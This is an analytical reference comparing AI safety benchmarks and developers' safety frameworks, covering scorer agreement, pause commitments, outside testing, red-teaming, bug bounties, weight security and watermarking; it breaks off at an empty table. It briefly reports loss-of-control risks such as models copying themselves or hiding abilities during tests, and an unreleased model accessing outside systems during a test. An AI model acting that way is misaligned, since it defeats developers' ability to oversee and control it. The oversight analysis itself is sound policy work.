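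These rates look better than they are, because two people who marked at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) ÷ (1 − E)

A is the share of pairs on which the scorers agreed, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. Calculating E requires knowing how often each scorer said yes. Neither team's account of the scoring gives a kappa or each scorer's rate, so the kappa estimates here assume that both scorers awarded marks at the final average rate, p. E is then p² + (1 − p)², the probability that both say yes plus the probability that both say no.

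| | Transparency Index, 2025 | White House study |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs scored | 1,300 | 480 |
| Disagreements | 138 | 117 |
| Agreement (A) | 89.4% | 75.6% |
| Average score (p) | 40.7% | 53.3% |
| Estimated chance agreement (E) | 51.7% | 50.2% |
| Estimated kappa | 0.78 | 0.51 |

In the White House study, chance alone would produce agreement on about 241 of the 480 pairs. The two scorers agreed on 122 more than that, about half of the remaining 239. Wang and colleagues describe this agreement as substantial, but the estimate suggests that the first round of scoring left much open to interpretation. On average, the scorers disagreed on about seven of each company's 30 indicators.

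The assumption about p is weakest for the Transparency Index. Its final average includes the 9.71 points that companies gained, on average, by responding to their draft scores. Using the average without those points, about 31 per cent, reduces the estimated kappa from 0.78 to 0.75, so the gap between the two benchmarks remains.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement to vaguely worded commitments and to differences in how much detail companies publish. Scorers who started with the finished criteria might have agreed more often. Wan and colleagues finalized their indicators before scoring, and the companies' own reports addressed each indicator separately, which probably made the evidence easier to judge.

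Two scorers can agree on a score that is wrong. If they work from the same collection of documents, both will miss any document outside it, and they may also misread an indicator in the same way. In the Transparency Index, the two scorers disagreed on 10.6 marks per company, and companies gained nearly as many by responding to their drafts. This suggests that the evidence matters as much as the scorers' judgement.

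Stelling and colleagues checked their marks differently. One researcher gave the initial marks for three of the dimensions, and another gave those for risk governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This helps keep the marks consistent across companies, but it doesn't produce two independent sets to compare, and a reviewer who sees an existing mark may be drawn towards it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable assessors could disagree, for instance about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 per cent. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 marks, so readers can at least check the ones they doubt.

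The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate how much the reviewers agreed. A domain average of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D. The written comments show that opinions differed. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Confidentiality may help reviewers grade powerful companies frankly, but the Institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

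Not every reviewer graded every domain, so grades are harder to compare across domains. Existential safety has the lowest grades, which may partly reflect stricter reviewers. Comparing companies within one domain is more reliable, as long as the same reviewers graded every company.

### Expert discretion or fixed rules?

The case for expert discretion is that a fact's importance can depend on other facts. A good whistleblowing policy is worth less at a company that punishes dissent, but a formula that averages scores for the policy and the treatment of dissent would still give credit for the policy. The Institute's reviewers could lower Meta's governance grade for this reason. In the domain on current harms, they could also mark down companies whose models did well on safety tests but whose products were involved in serious incidents. A fixed formula would have to set in advance how to weigh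 test scores against incidents such as a wrongful death.

Discretion may also make a benchmark harder to game. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A company that knows the rubric can write a document to fit it, but an expert who doubts the company's sincerity can still mark it down.

The main argument for fixed rules is that every company faces the same ones. Reviewers who choose their own weights can apply a standard to one company and unintentionally overlook it at another. This may have happened with military work. The Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed this work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed their bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were pursuing defence partnerships. The reviewers may have considered the other companies'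 military work without commenting on it, but readers cannot tell from the published grades. The Institute acknowledges the tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent.

Fixed rules still require judgement. Stelling and colleagues set weights according to their own view of what matters, and they still have to decide how well a passage meets a criterion. But they use the same weights for every company and publish them, so a reader who thinks governance deserves half of the total can recalculate every score. Readers can also reweight the Safety Index's six domains, at least roughly, but they can't change the emphasis within a domain or find out which indicator lowered a grade.

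Fixed rules are better for comparing companies, because consistency matters more there. A panel can consider things that a formula would miss, which helps when judging whether a company's conduct as a whole is acceptable. The Institute could get much of both benefits by asking reviewers to mark each indicator and state their weights before giving a domain grade, and then publishing the marks and weights anonymously. Reviewers could still depart from the calculated result if they explained why.

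## What do developers promise in their safety frameworks?

Developers promise far less in their safety frameworks than SaferAI's criteria require. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent, a third of the peer ceiling of 54 per cent. The table shows the overall scores and the scores on three of the four dimensions behind them. It omits the fourth, risk governance, which concerns roles and oversight inside the company.

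| Developer | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% |
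| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues treat Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the five leaders in capability. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside this group received the best mark. The leaders could copy the provisions that earned those marks. But a company with weaker models can easily make ambitious promises, since it may never have to carry them out.

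Some developers have published no framework. Stelling and colleagues list six that promised one at the Seoul summit but had not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still found none from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. Its reviewers gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F for safety frameworks. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

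### Which dangers do developers watch for?

Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four kinds of risk. The usual ones are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer can't stop it. Only Google DeepMind covers all four.

OpenAI got the highest mark for covering known risks, 63 per cent, because it divides loss of control into narrower dangers, such as a model copying itself or hiding its abilities during tests. This mark may be too high, since The Decoder reports that OpenAI treats these dangers as research categories, for which it is still developing threat models and tests.

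Companies rarely explain why they leave a risk out of their safety frameworks. Cohere is an exception. It says it excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because research on how likely these risks are is still immature. Stating the reason lets readers assess the exclusion and dispute it.

A risk missing from one document may appear in another. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor how people used its models. But OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. SaferAI scores one framework per company, so it can miss commitments like this.

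Only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios, which describe how a model could lead to a disaster. In one of Meta's, an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help, then steals valuable secrets or demands a ransom. The attack costs much less than criminals would charge for it. According to Meta, the ability to solve complex hacking exercises as well as a professional would make this possible. xAI sets out five steps in designing a biological or chemical weapon with AI. Scenarios like these help a company decide which abilities to test for and which step its protections should block. Neither company estimates how likely its scenarios are.

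The frameworks include almost no commitments to search for unknown risks. Nine companies scored zero for this, and the other three scored 10 per cent at most. Amazon and G42, for example, mention that red-teaming may reveal new risks, but neither commits to looking for new kinds of danger. OpenAI previously made such a commitment in its first framework, which set up a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

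Meta goes furthest in watching for new dangers after release. It plans workshops and periodic exercises, and would design new tests for any threats they revealed. But it would add a new danger to its framework only if a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so it could miss a model that made one difficult step much easier.

### How does a risk trigger a protection?

Under SaferAI's criteria, a company should link its risk tolerance to a measurable sign of danger and a required level of protection. Stelling and colleagues call the sign of danger a key risk indicator. A key control indicator measures how well the protections work. Once the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.

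Suppose a company accepts at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its model will help someone kill more than 1,000 people with a biological weapon. It measures danger by how many steps of a laboratory exercise novices can complete with the model's help. It measures protection by the success rate of jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing the model's safeguards. If novices complete half of the steps, the company requires that fewer than 1 per cent of jailbreaks succeed. It has to explain why 1 per cent is low enough to keep the risk within its tolerance.

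None of the twelve frameworks contains a complete rule of this kind. The table compares the invented example with typical wording.

| Part of the rule | Invented example | Published wording |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | At most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of more than 1,000 deaths | xAI: more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with no probability |
| Key risk indicator | Novices complete half of the steps | "Meaningful uplift", with no definition of meaningful |
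| Key control indicator | Fewer than 1% of jailbreaks succeed | Meta: risk reduced to "moderate levels", with no definition of moderate |
| If protection falls short | The company pauses | xAI: it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining their risk tolerance. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. It could release a model with a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of causing this harm without contradicting that definition. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term.

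Numerical danger thresholds are also rare, although OpenAI has one for AI that improves AI. A model crosses it if OpenAI can sustain five times its 2024 rate of progress for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which SaferAI's study doesn't cover, has a similar threshold. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026 and says it has been difficult to put into practice. A numerical threshold makes a promise easier to check only if the company can measure the quantity and show what caused it to change.

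Companies set clearer targets for security than for preventing misuse. G42 requires that even state-backed attackers be highly unlikely to obtain its most dangerous models. Google DeepMind uses security levels published by the research organisation RAND. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting a measurable target for preventing misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on targets for controlling a model that might act against its developer.

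The hardest part of the rule is showing that the required protection is enough. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 per cent, because it explains why the theft of certain models would be especially harmful and relates the required security to that threat. No company shows in advance that its protections would keep the risk within its tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that risk analysis may have the lowest peer ceiling of the four dimensions because it lacks established methods.

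### What protections do they promise?

Companies describe their security in the most detail. Amazon scored 74 per cent for writing nearly three pages on the subject and naming particular encryption standards. xAI scored zero because it stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the highest score for protection against misuse, at 40 per cent. OpenAI scored highest for protection against loss of control, at 30 per cent, and the median was 6 per cent.

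This order probably reflects what companies know how to do. Security teams can draw on decades of practice, whereas controlling a highly capable AI system that resists control is an unsolved research problem. Google DeepMind, for instance, says it is "actively researching approaches" to its highest level of this risk. Outsiders can't judge from that statement whether the company will be ready in time, though it may be an honest description of the state of the science.

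Companies also describe protections in less detail for more dangerous models. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed detailed protections for the models it already had, but only general outcomes for the next level up. OpenAI specified security measures for models with "High" capability but not for those in the more dangerous "Critical" category. G42 defined its protections against misuse for its first three levels but not for the fourth.

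A protection also has to be in place before it is needed, so the testing schedule matters. Anthropic got full marks because it promised to test both at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power. Naver promised to test every three months, or whenever a model's performance increased sixfold. Seven companies scored 10 per cent or less for their schedules, so they could go a long time between tests without breaking a promise.

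### Why "may" scores lower than "will"

SaferAI gives lower marks for discretionary wording because a company can't break a promise that lets it do as it likes. If a company writes that it "will" notify the police immediately of a threat, anyone who learns that it waited a month can say that it broke its promise, which they couldn't say if it had written "may". SaferAI does give some credit for outside audits, which can hold a company to account even if its public promises are loose.

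xAI made exactly this change. In February 2025 it promised in a draft framework to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and in the final version that August it wrote that it "may notify" them. It also dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and removed specific danger thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but it gave no public reason for the change that would rule this out.

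Google DeepMind also made its framework less specific in September 2025. It had committed to updating its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) through further testing, but now says only that it may do so if monitoring after release shows a need. It also replaced a threshold based on doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress with one based on unspecified "historical rates".

Stelling and colleagues accept that companies may need flexibility because nobody yet knows which protections will work. A company may also strengthen its practice while simplifying its framework. But outsiders can't tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment unless the company explains the change.

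### Promises that depend on competitors

Several companies also make their promises depend on what their competitors do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six frameworks refer to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly.

Some of these clauses let a company weaken its protections. OpenAI may do so if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, but it must first conclude that weakening its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed something similar if a competitor had crossed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind may lower its security for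 a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

Other clauses affect whether a company treats its model as dangerous at all. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so Meta could conclude that its model does not cross the threshold if a competitor has already released an equally capable one. Amazon and Microsoft compare their models with existing tools, which may include competitors' models.

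The argument for these clauses is that costly protections achieve little if an attacker can use another company's model instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed standards could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

Williams and colleagues raise two main objections. First, a company would have to judge the abilities and safeguards of a competitor's model, although it struggles to assess its own model and may know little about those safeguards. Second, some harms increase with the number of users. If a chatbot sometimes encourages people to harm themselves, a second chatbot with the same flaw can increase the number of people harmed.

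Small increases in risk can also compound. If each of ten successive releases were 5 per cent riskier than the one before, the last would be 63 per cent riskier than the starting point, yet each company could truthfully say it had added only a little. One careless company could also lead several others to lower their standards at once.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A promise to pause is the strongest commitment in a safety framework, because it applies when the other protections have failed. Stelling and colleagues scored such promises no higher than 50 per cent, a mark they gave to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version they scored for Anthropic, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment held regardless of what competitors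 did, except under a clause that let Anthropic lower its protections.

Anthropic replaced this commitment with version 3.0 in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. It still promises to delay its most capable models, those that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, in two situations:

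- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with comparable models have strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak protections, which is when the commercial pressure not to pause would be strongest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

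Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced the new version. It had found its danger thresholds ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Anthropic also said that governments had put competitiveness ahead of safety, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest protections alone. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

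Competition was the central reason. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-, and judged its framework the most detailed. But one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse it.

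Both sides have a point. A pause by one company might do little good if others continued, and GovAI concluded that admitting constraints is better than keeping promises a company won't follow. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen and that it had met its existing safety standard at reasonable cost. Withdrawing the promise before it became expensive to keep gives outsiders reason to doubt other promises that would be costly to keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

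Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It describes the goals as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Outsiders may now learn more about what the company is doing, but they have fewer commitments to hold the company to.

### The other developers' pause commitments

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. According to Fortune, the company had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a medium risk, but under the new version it would consider releasing a high-risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk one if a competitor had already released something similar. OpenAI still promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a High-capability model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also requires safeguards during development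 for a Critical one.

One Safety Index reviewer also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had retreated from its own. Stelling and colleagues had credited Meta with a clear commitment to stop development if its protections failed. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

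The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But all three made this conditional on other major companies, including those in China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

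OpenAI then slowed down without such an agreement. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical hacking abilities. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reports that the company paused work and slowed the model's development. Later that month, OpenAI said it had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company was preparing another version of its framework, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test.

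OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first of the company's models to cross the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. This is better evidence that a threshold can slow a developer down than any written promise. But less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release plan, and OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were sufficient. A longer delay while a competitor pulled ahead would be a harder test of whether a developer will keep to its threshold.

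## Which tests and technical protections can outsiders confirm?

Outsiders can often find out that a developer tested a model or offers a reward for reporting flaws. They can rarely check the test results, and they can learn almost nothing about how developers guard their model weights.

### What companies had documented by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues cover the most companies, but their evidence ends on 31 December 2024. They scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, and the average was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), Amazon and Meta (67 each) and IBM (53). Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest at 13 per cent.

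The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score doesn't show that signing changed what a company did.

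The table gives the average for each commitment, with this reference's count of the companies that earned full marks or none.

| Commitment | Average | Full marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
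| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Protection of model weights | 17% | 0 | 11 |

Some of these marks were easy to earn. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to advertise, but only five reported safety evaluations. Every company also got a mark for joining an AI safety forum, because all were in a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did by giving the institute access to new models before release.

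### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do things, such as breaking into a computer network, that would help an attacker or make the model hard to control. A model that refuses to answer or lacks the right tools may look safer than it is, so testers try to draw out its full ability. They may give it software tools, more computing time or many attempts, or use a version trained without refusals. In one hacking test, Meta let its Muse Spark model submit up to 100 answers per challenge.

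Newer evidence from the Future of Life Institute covers nine developers' models that were on the market in spring 2026. Five developers reported such tests on their flagship models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five tested for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and for some form of deception or misalignment. Of the five, only xAI reported nothing on whether its model could speed up AI research. OpenAI reported no tests for harmful manipulation. Z.ai published a score on a public hacking benchmark, but presented it as a measure of ability rather than risk. The Institute found no tests from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

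These counts show who reported tests, not whose model is safer, since developers' results are hard to compare. They also don't show what a developer did with the results. Meta found that, without safeguards, Muse Spark met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It released the model after judging that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". xAI reported results for Grok 4.1 but assigned it no risk level, so readers can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

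For risk assessment overall, the Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F. The Institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead of the other two leaders because it tests for more risks and uses a wider range of outside testers. One reviewer objected that even the leaders define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test.

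In the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose risk evaluations but say little about their methods, and often leave out details that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. A company must release its code and prompts to earn the index's mark for reproducibility. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model's capabilities, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

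Wan and colleagues also ask about mitigations, the protections that a company adds during the later stages of training. They check whether the company lists them, says which risk each one addresses, and publishes evidence that they work. These questions are among the index's 30 indicators on the model and its release. Companies satisfied 13.8 of the 30 on average, with a range from 5 to 28. Only some companies let outsiders test their models before release.

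### Red-teaming

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while red-teamers look for ways to make it misbehave. Wang and colleagues found public evidence of internal red-teaming at seven of the 16 companies, external red-teaming at eight, and at least one of the two at ten. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for covering every risk in the commitment, which lists weapons, hacking, self-replication, the use of tools and physical systems, and societal harms such as bias.

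These marks depend heavily on how a company describes its red-teaming exercises. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones but got no marks, because it hadn't shown that the internal ones covered the right risks or that the external ones were organised in enough detail. Scale AI got the mark for external red-teaming by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Amazon described its methods but not what they revealed, so it got no mark for reporting results. Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI did get that mark.

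The Safety Index has no separate indicator for red-teaming, but its evidence includes some recent examples. In one, Anthropic asked nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to probe Claude Opus 4.7's ability to help with weapons. They found it good at combining published research but weak at new approaches, and it needed considerable guidance in the catastrophic scenarios. Readers learn much more from this than from a statement that red-teaming took place, but they still rely on Anthropic's account of what the experts found.

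### How independent are the outside testers?

Outside testers can find dangers that a developer missed or had reason to play down. Four of the nine developers the Institute covered documented outside testing of their flagship models before release. Anthropic named only the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI used that body and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with several private organisations. One of these was Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and also worked with Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing.

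The terms of the work affect how much an outside test is worth. The table shows what the four developers disclosed about theirs.

| Developer | Payment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Offered to all testers, though some decline | Up to three weeks; versions without refusals; capped number of queries | OpenAI must approve results from before release |
| Google DeepMind | Compensation for testers' time | Up to three weeks; no safety filters; usually a capped number of queries | The company publishes its own summary |
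| Anthropic | Not disclosed | Pre-release versions, including the model's written reasoning; length not disclosed | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Versions without refusals; capped number of queries; length not disclosed | Testers' rights not disclosed |

Payment can make a tester reluctant to report bad news. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they never make payment depend on the results, which removes the most obvious incentive to please them. But a tester that relies on repeat business still has a reason to keep its client happy. OpenAI says it has no financial ties to the two government institutes or to METR, apart from the free model use it provides to testers who need it.

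Ownership can create a similar conflict. Scale AI was one of Meta's testers, and Meta bought a large stake in it in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe the deal as a major acquisition. Meta didn't say whether its testers were financially or commercially independent of it.

Limits on testers' access can make a model look safer than it is. If testers can use only the public product and get no dangerous answers, the model may be unable to produce them, or a filter that an attacker might later get around may have blocked them. Testers can find out which by using a version without refusals or filters, but they still need time. Failing to find a serious flaw in three weeks is weak evidence that determined attackers won't find one in a year.

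Testers may also want to keep their questions secret, since a developer that records them could train its model to pass. Google DeepMind says it does not log or retain testers' inputs or the model's outputs unless both sides agree to share them. OpenAI offers not to retain this data if testers ask and it is technically possible.

A developer that controls what is published about outside tests can also leave out unfavourable results. If five organisations test a model and one finds a serious flaw, the developer's public summary could accurately describe the other four tests and omit that one. The Institute reports no case of this, but readers would have no way to detect one. OpenAI lets testers check its summaries for accuracy and publish freely about tests they run on the released model, but those later findings come too late to affect the decision to release it.

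Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on a flaw could help people exploit it. OpenAI says some testers, including the government institutes in some cases, prefer to keep their full findings private. An outside body could still check whether the developer's summary was complete without publishing the sensitive details.

Testing before public release can also miss risks from internal deployment, when a company's staff use the model. OpenAI disclosed that its outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Institute writes that no other company disclosed the order of these steps, but its evidence sheet records that Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use.

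An independent review goes further than an outside test because the reviewer checks the developer's own tests, including the records and the conclusions drawn from them. The Institute found no such review for any of the nine flagship models. No developer fully met the Institute's description of an A grade in risk assessment, which includes independent review. Readers therefore have to rely on the developers' own accounts of most of the capability tests.

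### Controlled trials with people

A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps someone who wants to cause harm. Researchers give one group access to the model and another only ordinary resources, such as the internet, and compare how well they do on a relevant task. This can reveal what a written test can't. Google DeepMind points out that text-based tests capture practical laboratory skill poorly, so a model might answer every question correctly and still be of little help to a novice in a lab.

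No developer reported an uplift trial on the flagship model the Institute assessed, and one reviewer called this "a big threat vector". Some had run or taken part in trials on earlier models. Anthropic ran two on Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which biologists with doctorates planned how to reconstruct a virus. OpenAI has mentioned none since it released GPT-5. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded a trial that Panoplia Laboratories ran in a real laboratory with novices and several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

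Google DeepMind also used a controlled study to measure how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could manipulate people. The model changed participants' beliefs more effectively than a comparison without AI, but no more effectively than its predecessor, and the result stayed below the company's alert threshold. The Institute didn't count the study as an uplift trial, though the study shows that a developer can test a current model on people.

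Laboratory trials take longer, so a newer model may come out before a trial finishes, as happened at Anthropic. A trial on an older model is still useful evidence, but it may underestimate how much help the current model gives.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty can bring in many more people to look for flaws than a developer could hire, and it can continue after release. At the end of 2024, eight of the 16 White House signatories had a bounty that covered their AI systems. Four had set up a bounty or contest specifically for AI, seven had extended an existing programme, and three of these companies had done both.

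In 2026, the Institute found programmes at five of its nine developers, but they pay for different things:

| Developer | What it pays for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks that get answers to harmful biological questions; security flaws | $35,000 |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks that get answers to biological questions | $25,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Abuse and security flaws in AI products, including "rogue actions" | $20,000 |
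| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extraction of training data | $30,000 |
| xAI | Ordinary security flaws; model behaviour is excluded | $20,000 |

Only the first three clearly reward people for finding unsafe behaviour. The Institute's summary lists a Meta bounty that covers catastrophic risks, but its evidence sheet describes one limited to privacy and security.

Even when a bounty exists, outsiders may learn little from it. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who can take part and require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google's programme is open to almost anyone and lets researchers choose when to publish, although it expects advance notice. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic full credit for its invitation-only programme, but Wan and colleagues gave it no mark because they ask for a public one.

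### Protection of model weights

Weight protection had the lowest average score in the White House study. No frontier model developer documented all three measures in the pledge: secure storage, an insider-threat programme and restricted access. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI documented two each, and Amazon and Google documented one each. OpenAI, for example, described an internal service that controls which staff can access sensitive resources, including weights. Only Anthropic indicated that it ran an insider-threat programme.

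Wang and colleagues report two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent. By this reference's calculation, the difference comes entirely from Palantir. In the lower average, Palantir is one of eleven companies that score zero. In the higher one, it automatically scores 100 per cent because Wang and colleagues don't consider it a developer of frontier models. Leaving Palantir out gives 18 per cent, so the result is poor however Palantir is treated. The overall average of 53 per cent includes Palantir's automatic marks.

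Security concerns may explain some of the missing disclosures, but at least one company had documented each of the three measures. Wang and colleagues argue that other companies could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

No newer benchmark has replaced this record. The Institute notes that six of its nine developers keep the weights of their flagship models private, while DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai publish theirs. It labels the private weights "protected" in its evidence sheet, but this means only that the companies haven't released them and doesn't show whether they could be stolen.

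### Watermarking

A watermark is a hidden pattern in text, images or audio that lets a detector recognise the content as AI-generated. A developer can instead attach metadata, a label stored in the file that records where the content came from. Metadata is easier to remove, whether deliberately or by accident.

The 92 per cent average in the White House study includes automatic marks for companies whose models produce no images or audio. Among the eight companies whose models do, the average was 84 per cent, still higher than for any other commitment. All but Apple had documented a watermark or label for images. An established industry standard helps to explain these results, since six of the eight sit on the steering committee of the coalition that sets it.

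Wang and colleagues had credited OpenAI with tamper-resistant watermarking of images and audio, but in 2026 the Institute found only removable metadata on images from ChatGPT. OpenAI has also developed a watermark for text, but has held it back because people could defeat it by altering the text and because it might stigmatise non-native English speakers.

Google DeepMind marks text and images with SynthID, which leaves a pattern in text by adjusting the model's choice of words. Only approved journalists, media professionals and researchers can use its online detector, so most people can't check a suspicious text. Meta adds visible labels, hidden watermarks and metadata to realistic images made with its Meta AI assistant. The Institute found no watermarking at Anthropic, xAI or Mistral.

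It also credits Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, because China requires AI companies to label generated content and has taken action against some that didn't. This makes labelling likely, but a legal requirement is weaker evidence than a test of the companies' output.

### How widely do developers document each safeguard?

The table ranks each safeguard by the share of companies with public evidence of at least one form of it, using the 2026 figure where there is one. The counts were made for this reference from the evidence that the two groups published.

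| Safeguard | End of 2024, Wang and colleagues | June 2026, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
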